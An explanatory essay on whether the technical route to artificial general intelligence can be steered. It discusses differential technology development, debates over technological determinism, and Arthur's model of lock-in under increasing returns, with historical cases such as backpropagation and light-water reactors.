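# Whether the path to AGI can be changed, and whether changing it is desirable

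## What would it mean to change the path to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Engineers might build such a system by more than one technical route, and some researchers think the route affects how dangerous the system will be. If they are right, a funder or government that worries about the danger has a reason to favour one route over another. Whether anyone has the power to change the route is a separate question from whether they should try.

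People who work on AGI do not agree on a definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that companies use. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan note that the path could depend on whether a system has to match humans or exceed them, and whether it has to do so at all tasks or only most.

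*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted domains of mental ability, such as reasoning and visual processing. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A researcher who accepts this definition will probably think the approach behind those models lacks something basic, but one who defines AGI by economic output might not count the missing memory as a gap, as long as the system did the work.

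A paradigm is a broad technical approach with its own methods, tools and community. Two paradigms are symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules by hand, and deep learning, in which programs learn from examples. The path to AGI is the sequence of paradigms and designs through which people reach it. Steering means acting to change which path they take.

Changing the path to AGI means changing the direction of development, which is separate from its speed and from how people use the result. A government that funds research on copying human brains into computers instead of research on language models is trying to change the direction. Capping the size of all AI training for a year would change the speed, and barring finished systems from controlling weapons would change the use.

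The case for slowing down need not depend on a view about direction. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper in economic theory, gives two reasons for scaling up a technology slowly: people learn more about it along the way, and they have more time to build institutions and safeguards. Both reasons hold even if the slower path leads to the same technology.

A rule meant to slow AGI development may also change its direction, unless it slows every approach equally. For example, a cap on large training runs slows the approaches that need them but not the others.

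### The path in late 2026

The current path to AGI relies on deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how it works. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The network learns patterns from the data, simple ones in the early layers and more abstract ones in later layers, without anyone writing rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence.

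In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each part of the input matters for interpreting the rest. Transformers made large language models possible. Developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text, mostly by having them predict what comes next. This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers then found that performance improved in a regular way as they added data, computing power and model size. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this scaling was the main driver of AI progress over the last decade. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

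After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers addressed this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. At first the rewards came from human judgements, and this method produced ChatGPT in 2022. Later, developers rewarded models for answers that a computer could check, such as maths solutions or code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the resulting shift to reasoning models from 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, a process called readable reasoning or chain of thought.

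Developers made that turn partly because plain scaling had become harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they have already used most of the high-quality text on the internet. Money and electricity also limit how much more they can gain from size alone. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from training after the first stage and from letting models compute for longer on each question.

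The latest stage is the language agent, a system that uses a large language model to plan and act over many steps. Developers give the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory store and a way to run code, and add software that lets it pursue a goal with little supervision. Each stage has built on the earlier ones, so an agent in 2026 still contains a transformer, which developers still begin by pre-training on a large amount of text.

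### What else there could be

The main alternatives differ a good deal in how far they depart from this.

- Symbolic AI would return to explicit knowledge and rules of inference, and hybrid systems would join such rules to neural networks.
- World models learn to predict how an environment will change, so that a system can plan by trying out actions in the model first. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents them as a promising foundation for AGI.
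- Brain-like AGI, or neuromorphic AGI, would borrow the learning principles of the human brain without copying any one brain. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects this paradigm, and not language models, to produce AI far beyond human ability.
- Whole brain emulation would scan a particular person's brain, turn the scan into a detailed model and run the model on a computer.
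- Brute-force search would let huge amounts of computing power stand in for understanding, for instance by breeding and selecting programs as evolution does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched this route in a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*.

It is partly a matter of taste how new a paradigm must be to count as a different path. The 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree, in which today's language models share a recent ancestor with all other chatbots but only a very distant one with everything else descended from the early multi-layer networks of 1967. If AGI needs a new paradigm, it is then useful to ask how far back that paradigm splits from today's language models. The essay's guess is that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning.

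Some of these branches would be easier to steer AI development toward than others. A company that changes how it rewards its models during training can keep its chips, its data and most of its staff. Switching to world models would require more changes, though much of the work on them already uses deep learning. Whole brain emulation would require brain scanners and neuroscientists, and the company could contribute little besides computing power. Someone can therefore think that replacing deep learning is hopeless but that influencing which kind of deep learning system gets built is quite possible.

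### Differential technological development

The standard source for the idea of steering technology for the sake of safety is Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing it is probably impossible. Bans can be broken, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", or "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while hastening beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. Later writers often shorten the name to differential technology development.

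The same passage already contains a choice between kinds of AI. Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, before advanced nanotechnology, since a superintelligence could help to manage nanotechnology's dangers and the reverse was not true. But Bostrom allowed one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, then nanotechnology might be worth having first, because it would make uploading much easier. So the preferred route to superintelligence could reverse the preferred order of the two technologies. (Not everyone would now accept the starting point. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing at all, one sign of how hard it is to class technologies as safe or dangerous.)

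Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* sorts risk-reducing technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as a filter on a power station does. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects without changing it. Substitute technologies provide the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A safer kind of AGI would be a substitute for a more dangerous kind, and steering towards it is the special case of Bostrom's idea in which both technologies are forms of AGI.

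A safety method that developers can attach to almost any AI system improves the result without changing the path. *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?*, a question posted on an online forum, draws this distinction and adds that a safer substitute path must be competitive, meaning that it must not cost much more or give up much capability. Where such a path exists, the post advises AI developers to work on it and to publish selectively, so that their results help others on that path more than those on other paths.

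Choosing one path need not close the others permanently. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. On that view, early events affect later technology only temporarily. The order in which technologies arrive could still matter a great deal. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) argues for whole brain emulation for this reason. Eth assumes that AGI programmed from scratch will follow sooner or later, and would like emulated people, who could think much faster than biological ones, to be there to build it carefully.

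### What anyone who wants to steer has to defend

In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, which restates the idea for research policy, Sandbrink et al. (2024) say that applying it requires the ability to anticipate what technologies will do and to intervene in their relative timing. They judge that both are sometimes possible, and their model case is the development of low-emission energy. AGI raises two further worries: it is not obvious that there is a second path to choose, and work meant for one path may help another. A full case for steering therefore rests on four claims.

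1. More than one path is open. At least two routes could lead to AGI within a similar period, and neither the nature of the problem nor commercial pressure forces everyone onto the same one.
2. Someone has the leverage to choose. Leverage is how much an actor's money, work or authority changes the outcome compared with what would have happened anyway. Bostrom's own remark on the power to affect technology was that its extent depends on who "we" are, and a graduate student, a foundation and the United States government will get different answers here.
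3. People can tell which path is better, and can tell early enough to act on it.
4. The attempt does more good than harm, once its side effects are in the count.

The case depends on all four claims, so moderate confidence in each means low confidence in the whole. Someone who gives the first claim a 70 percent chance, and each later claim 70 percent assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole case about 24 percent.

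Eth's proposal shows how each claim can fail. Suppose a foundation accepts the argument for whole brain emulation and funds nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that would record activity inside living brain cells. Eth considers emulation unlikely without them. If AGI from scratch is bound to arrive decades before emulation, the first claim is false and the money cannot change which comes first. (This is roughly the forum post's view of emulation's chances.) If emulation is within reach but other funders would have paid for the same probes in the same year, the foundation has no leverage.

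Suppose the foundation brings emulation forward. Bostrom, as Eth reads him, leaned towards building AGI from scratch first, because people will have to face that dangerous transition anyway and emulation would add another one before it. If Bostrom was right, the foundation will have moved the world onto the worse path. Even if Eth was right that emulation is the better destination, the grant could still backfire. Probes good enough to help with emulation would also reveal a lot about how brains learn, and somebody might use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AGI before any emulation was ready. Bostrom and Eth both rank neuromorphic AGI as the least safe of the three.

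## Would AGI take the same form whatever anyone chose?

Trying to change the path to AGI is pointless if only one path is possible. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely settled the course of technology, and that people will develop much the same things in much the same order whatever they decide now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

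This picture combines three theses: that people will build AGI at all, that they will build it at about a particular time, and that it will have a particular design. Someone can accept one without the others. Barnett and colleagues mention that the Mesopotamians wrote on clay, the Egyptians on papyrus and the Chinese on bamboo, and take this as a sign that civilisations converge on writing. But the scripts differed in design, and this mattered later. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg but benefited much less from it, because they needed thousands of characters where European printers needed a few dozen letters.

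Only the thesis about design directly rules out steering. Timing matters too, because making one kind of AGI arrive before another requires changing when at least one of them arrives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues from a self-described technological determinist, accepts that AI will transform society but argues that the route matters. It compares this to the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to hold its colonies forever, so they were going to become independent. The United States won independence quickly, Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, and in India the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

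### Inventions that several people make at once

The case for a fixed path begins with dependence. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before people could generate electricity. Technologies therefore form a tree of prerequisites, which nobody designed and which inventors can only explore. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accepts the prerequisites but replies that they leave plenty of choice at any given level of knowledge. Programmers did not have to develop tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them, for example. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users, so both sides of this exchange have something to sell.)

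An invention can't come before its prerequisites, but Barnett and colleagues' argument also requires it to come soon after them, and often it hasn't. The historian Anton Howes, quoted in Capitalism Magazine's *Howes*, gives the example of John Kay's flying shuttle, which made weavers far more productive in the 1730s. It required a little extra wood and string and no new science, yet weavers had worked without it for some five thousand years.

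The main evidence on the other side is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to make aluminium, which runs a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. Kelly (2010) quotes an early catalogue of parallel inventions that lists at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to railways. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians who counted 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once need explaining.

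A list of striking cases cannot show how common the pattern is. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas people know will be big and much less common for the rest. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports Clancy's tentative figures: perhaps 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and an invention has about an 8 percent chance of being reinvented within the next decade. Studies of inventions disagree considerably, but these figures are far lower than they would be if multiple discovery were the normal pattern, as Merton held. They probably understate how likely independent discovery is for AGI, though, because hardly any idea is more obviously big. If one group missed a workable approach, many others would be looking for it.

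Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process in the same year, which is good evidence that neither man was essential to its invention. If Hall had become a lawyer, the process would still have appeared that year. But both men drew on the same chemistry, so their agreement is little evidence of what would have happened if chemistry had developed differently. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require re-running history and getting the same result each time.

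Clancy attempts the thought experiment in *Are technologies inevitable*. Inventors work largely by combining existing technologies, and there are so many possible combinations that a small early difference could lead to quite different technologies. Clancy judges that this case for strong path dependence goes too far, because few of the combinations may be useful and inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. Inventors can probably also reach the same regularities of nature by many routes. Whether AGI has one design or several then depends on how many of the possible designs would work, which nobody knows yet.

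### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, which developers use to train nearly all deep learning systems, allows a test of the claim within AI. It calculates how much a network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, so that training can adjust every weight to reduce the error. Developers could also calculate these numbers by working forwards through the network once for each weight, but a network with a million weights would then need a million passes. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error, which gives all the numbers in one backward pass. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the whole calculation typically takes two or three times as many operations as running the network once. The forward method would take that many operations for every weight.

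Backpropagation saves so much computation that several people discovered it. Control engineers were using the underlying idea by the early 1960s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the first explicit and efficient version to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos described an application to neural networks in 1981, and David Parker and Yann LeCun published related work in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves, and Parker drew attention to Werbos's work. In an interview cited in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton confirmed that many people had invented backpropagation before the 1986 paper.

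The history of backpropagation strongly supports determinism about the algorithm itself, but it gives weaker support to determinism about timing. Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the paper that made the method popular. Interest then fell again when a rival technique, the support vector machine, did better at recognising handwritten digits, and it recovered only in the 2010s, with the help of cheap graphics chips. Agreement on backpropagation also did not determine the design of the systems that developers train with it, which include image recognisers, language models and world models.

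Barnett and colleagues offer a more recent example of invention following its prerequisites. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. But the starting date depends on the training method, since a more efficient one would have needed less computing power and could have worked earlier. The example also doesn't show what else people might have built with the same chips.

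Drago thinks deliberate choices brought this technology forward by decades. Google published the transformer paper when keeping it secret might have earned more, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. "Decades" is hard to defend because so many other groups were working on neural networks by then. But even a few years could change which of two closely matched approaches came first.

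### Isolated societies and decisive moments

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids, used the concept of zero and ran bureaucracies that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They also note that vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, independently evolved eyes with much the same camera-like structure.

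Drago's best counterexample comes from the same part of the world, Mesoamerica, where people put wheels on toys but built no carts. The Maya even built an almost perfectly straight road more than sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, which would support the determinist, because the efficient solution would then have been different there. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts. Drago also cites Roman concrete, a technique that builders lost for nearly two thousand years, and an ancient Greek mechanical computer that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century.

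A determinist can reply that Mexico has wheeled vehicles now. Drago objects that a thesis with no time limit is unfalsifiable, and that adopting a technology from another society is different from inventing it independently. The objection is fair, and it shows why long-run convergence is of limited use in thinking about AGI. Even a twenty-year gap between two designs would give people who feared one of them plenty of time to act.

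The comparison with the Aztecs has another weakness when applied to AI, because today's AI companies are not isolated from one another. They read the same papers, compete for the same researchers and buy similar chips, so copying could explain the similarities between their systems just as well as necessity could.

Other critics of the essay stress decisive moments. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the alert, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, though protocol required him to. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war. If a few people at a few moments matter this much, the critics argue, small differences will accumulate across many technologies, and histories will diverge.

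Petrov is a better example of how much individuals matter than of how technologies diverge, because nuclear weapons would have had the same design whatever he did that night. Small differences can accumulate if nothing corrects them. If one laboratory drops an idea and a rival finds it a year later, the difference disappears. But if the laboratory's choice leads thousands of other people to buy equipment and train students for one approach, the difference grows. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how such an early lead can decide which technology wins.

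### Nuclear weapons, cloning and restraint

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held some technologies back. In their view, the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants supplied electricity at a similar price. They think a fair test needs a technology with no substitute. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful than any alternative, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Attempts to control other technologies failed too. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

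Human cloning is the hard case for Barnett and colleagues, because it has been feasible for about a generation and no country has developed it. They answer that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a significant advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence against their view. Critics have replied that a state able to produce many copies of its greatest mathematicians might gain enormously. But the state would still have to wait for the clones to grow up, which is much of Barnett and colleagues' point, whereas an AI company can copy a finished system in far less time.

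Drago thinks this part of the essay looks like a retreat. Barnett and colleagues first claimed that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, but they now apply the claim only to technologies that bring a large and quick advantage. Drago suspects that they judge the advantage by the outcome, so that anything people failed to develop counts as unimportant. To avoid this, a determinist would have to measure the advantage beforehand. AGI would score very high on any such measure because it could do useful work in almost every occupation. Drago's objection therefore weakens the general theory of history more than its application to AGI.

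Attempts to control technology have had more mixed results than the essay's examples suggest. Countries hold fewer nuclear weapons than they did at the height of the Cold War, and none has used one in war since 1945. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries, even though anyone who obtained it could have made a fortune. But a single empire held that secret, long before the internet, so the case is only weak evidence about AI.

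These cases test whether people can go without a technology altogether, but steering AGI requires only that they choose one version over another. On that question, Barnett and colleagues' account of nuclear power weakens their own argument. If people can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs about as much, they could restrain a dangerous design of AGI when a safer one came close to it in ability and price. Drago's favourite precedent is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. Steering therefore depends heavily on how close the safer design comes, which we can't learn from past bans.

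Some critics hope that better coordination will change the pattern. Humanity does not act as a single agent today, but they think its capacity for joint action is growing, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could also choose among technologies. But this might take centuries, while AGI could arrive within decades or sooner. A narrower agreement among the few countries and companies able to train the largest systems would not require such a civilisation. It would also have to bind far fewer parties than most of the bans in the essay, which had to restrain large numbers of printers, smugglers or programmers.

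### Agents and tools

Barnett and colleagues are most concerned with the choice between agents that do whole jobs and tools that assist human workers. They think agents will prevail whatever anyone prefers. In their example, a vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster, but a person still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans unaided needs no person there, so a manufacturer could produce a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues concede that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited, but in the long run they expect the same logic to apply to virtually every job.

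Drago thinks tools could remain competitive. A company that sells tools to individuals has more customers and gets feedback faster than one that sells automation to large firms, so its products might improve and become cheaper more quickly, as solar panels did. Drago would also back powerful systems for single fields, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and personal models that learn from one individual and act for them. Drago sees a reason to hurry, because people who have already lost their jobs to automation will have less money to spend on tools.

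Drago's reply relied partly on the poor performance of agents in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The point about learning from customers still holds, but companies that sell agents learn from their customers too. Even without a theory of history, Barnett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least for work where an agent alone does as well as a person with a tool, because using the agent saves the employer a salary.

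Their conclusion is about autonomy, however, and doesn't settle which paradigm AGI will follow. A language agent, a brain-like system and an emulated person could each do a whole job without help. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who hopes that AI will remain a tool than for someone who prefers one kind of agent to another, provided that the preferred kind is not much more expensive.

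Barnett and colleagues also concede more about timing than their title suggests. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. If hiring engineers can hasten automation, its date is not fixed. Drago goes further and describes Mechanize's own work as differential technology development, because it would speed up automation relative to the tools that might help people compete with it.

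### The bitter lesson

AI research has its own version of the argument for convergence. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, reviews seventy years of the field in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes that general methods able to use more and more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, and he attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were constant, which leaves adding their own knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. That knowledge helps at first, but it makes the program more complicated and harder to scale, and a simpler method overtakes it as computing power grows.

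Sutton draws examples from several parts of AI. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use any amount of computation.

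If Sutton is right, competition will push developers towards search and learning even if they would prefer to build something else, and symbolic AI that depends on handwritten knowledge will lose. Unlike most of the historical cases, this is evidence about design. But search and learning include a very broad class of designs. Language models, world models and brain-like AGI all learn, and Sutton specifically names brute-force search.

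Sutton does not think that the lesson favours language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it an interesting question whether they are an example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb human knowledge from text, and the supply of text is limited. He expects language models to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, trying things and seeing what happens. Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then add learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge is possible in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people become attached to it.

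In July 2026 Sutton acted on this view by founding a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. As Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), it aims to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of a thorough reworking. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Many people who scale up language models justify their approach with the bitter lesson, so the same principle has led well-informed people to pursue opposite designs for AGI.

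The lesson also concerns the long run, after computing power has grown for longer than a typical research project lasts. Methods that eventually lost did well for years first, and language processing took decades to shift to statistical methods. A design that will eventually lose could therefore still reach AGI first, which is all that Eth's case for whole brain emulation requires.

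## How can an early lead decide which technology wins?

An early lead is more likely to last when a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns. This happens with many technologies because users find faults, manufacturers fix them, and workers train on whatever machine is already common. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive with use because builders take the best dam sites first, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

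Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduces the idea with an island where cars arrive before there is a rule about which side of the road to drive on. At first people drive on both sides. If one side happens to get well ahead, everyone else joins it, and a small payment to individual drivers will no longer get them to switch. The winning side need not be the better one, and nobody could have predicted it from the drivers' preferences. Economists were slow to accept that the idea was important. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it.

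### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, when their old equipment wears out. Each must choose A or B on arrival and keep it. Half of them, type R, prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. The benefit a person gets from a technology depends on this preference and on how many people have already adopted it (nA for A and nB for B).

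| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (prefers A) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S (prefers B) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is what a type R person would get from A if nobody had adopted it yet, and r is how much each earlier adoption adds to that. The other symbols are defined the same way. Because type R people prefer A, aR is larger than bR, and because type S people prefer B, bS is larger than aS.

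At the start everyone chooses their favourite. But a type R person will abandon A once B pays more, which happens when bR + r·nB exceeds aR + r·nA. Rearranging this gives the switching condition:

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r

People give up their preferred technology when the rival's lead in adoptions is greater than the strength of their preference divided by the value of one earlier adoption. Type S people, who prefer B, therefore abandon it when nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

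Arthur imagines an observer who knows all these numbers but not the order in which people will arrive. To this observer, each arrival is like a coin toss. A type R person increases A's lead by one and a type S person reduces it by one, so the lead follows a random walk while it stays between the two thresholds. Once it passes either threshold, both types choose the technology that is ahead, and that technology's lead grows with every later arrival. This is lock-in, and Arthur shows that in this model it eventually happens with probability one.

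The result depends on increasing returns. If earlier adoptions didn't affect a technology's appeal, each type would always buy its favourite and the market would settle near an even split. If they made a technology less attractive, both types would turn to whichever technology was behind, which would narrow the gap. In either case the order of arrivals wouldn't matter. With increasing returns, the observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market but not which one.

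### A worked example

In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Puffert uses an example in which each person's favourite technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with a payoff of 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1. The favourite starts with an advantage of 2, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff, so people abandon their favourite once the rival leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 adoptions. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs are equal, so if people then stay with their favourite, a lead of 21 produces lock-in.

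If the technologies start even, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The average number of adoptions before lock-in is the distance to one threshold multiplied by the distance to the other, which is 21 × 21 = 441.

If A starts with a lead of 7, it is 28 steps from defeat. The two thresholds are 42 steps apart, so A's chance of winning is 28/42, or two thirds. This is the standard solution to the gambler's ruin problem, in which gamblers play until one is broke, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses it too. Seven early adoptions double A's odds of winning from 1:1 to 2:1, in a contest that usually lasts for hundreds of adoptions.

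The strength of supporters' preferences also affects which technology wins. If A's supporters valued their preference at 4 instead of 2, they would keep choosing A until B led by more than 40, and A would win about two thirds of the time from an even start.

After lock-in, a small subsidy does nothing. Suppose B is 100 adoptions behind. A's lead is worth 10 to every new adopter, and a preference for B offsets only 2 of that, so even someone who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 8 to choose it. Someone who prefers A needs more than 12. Both figures rise with each further adoption of A. But a subsidy of 1, paid from an even start to everyone who chooses B, would lower the lead B needs to win to 11 adoptions and raise the lead A needs to 31, increasing B's chance of winning from 50 to 74 percent. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it from the outset.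 A government that wants to keep both technologies alive has a harder task, since a small subsidy to the one behind changes nothing and a large one can drive out the leader.

### Is the winner ever the wrong one?

In the worked example neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in disappoints half of the adopters without leaving society as a whole much worse off. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) also describes a case in which everyone has the same preferences and the result is plainly bad. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Yet after ninety adoptions B would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A. The first hundred adopters get a total of 1,450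 from A and would have got 1,750 from B.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that such stories fail to distinguish between three claims, which they called degrees of path dependence.

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A factory owner may choose a power system that will govern the plant for decades, having taken all of that into account.
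- Second-degree: the chosen path turns out worse than another, but nobody could have known this when they chose it.
- Third-degree: the chosen path is worse, and people had both the knowledge and a workable way to do better, then or later, but did not.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that harmless persistence and honest mistakes are common. They think avoidable error is rare because a known improvement is a chance to make money, and they say nobody has convincingly documented a case in a market. In Arthur's example, an owner of B who could see the payoffs would pay the first ten adopters a little over 6 each and the next ten a little over 3 each. After that, B's payoff would match that of an unused A without a subsidy. The owner would have spent a little over 90 to produce a gain of 300, and could recover the money by charging later adopters more. The owner of A could also offer subsidies,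 but has less future profit to pay for them.

They also dispute the standard examples. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette and could record for longer. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. If that history is right, Betamax lost despite an early lead and increasing returns, because customers cared about VHS's modest advantage in recording time.

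The QWERTY keyboard is a less clear case. The economic historian Paul David argued that it beat better layouts because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put the advantage of its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout, at 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to justify retraining. This is good evidence that typists now lose little by using QWERTY. But as Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing schools, so QWERTY may still have won through an early accident.

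Puffert replies more generally that the owner of B can rescue the market only by foreseeing the payoffs, which people usually can't do with a new technology. David had already suggested that lock-in is sometimes interesting because it happens before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. By the time people do know, it may be too late for any of them to act alone. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) explains that a firm that switches alone pays the cost of switching and loses the benefit of using what its competitors use, even if all of them would gain by switching together.

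If nobody can tell in advance which path to AGI is more dangerous, the world may well end up on the worse one through an honest mistake, but steering would be guesswork. If people can tell, the mistake is avoidable, and Liebowitz and Margolis would expect somebody to profit from the better path. This works for video recorders because the people who want longer tapes also buy the machines. But most of the people a less dangerous AGI would make safer would not be its customers, and some are not yet born, so its developer could not charge them for the benefit.

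### Light-water reactors

The best-known serious case of lock-in is the nuclear power station. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the reactor and to slow down neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Other designs use heavy water, or slow the neutrons with graphite and cool the reactor with gas. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argues that light water came to dominate although engineers considered it inferior to other designs. The United States Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines, which need a compact reactor, so it had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors.

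In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade journal that accepts Cowan's explanation. The case fits Arthur's model in that builders and operators learn from each reactor, which makes the next one of the same type more attractive. It fits less well in that the Navy's programme was hardly a small random event. The Navy was a very large buyer that chose a design for its own purposes, which had little to do with cheap or safe electricity.

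The dispute is about whether light water was inferior. Britain tried the alternative, building gas-cooled reactors in the 1950s and 1960s and then choosing another gas-cooled design, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, over American light water. According to *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, critics have called that choice one of the worst decisions a British government ever made. Physics World reports that most of Britain's first-generation reactors had already run late and over budget, and calls the refusal to adopt light water a major problem.

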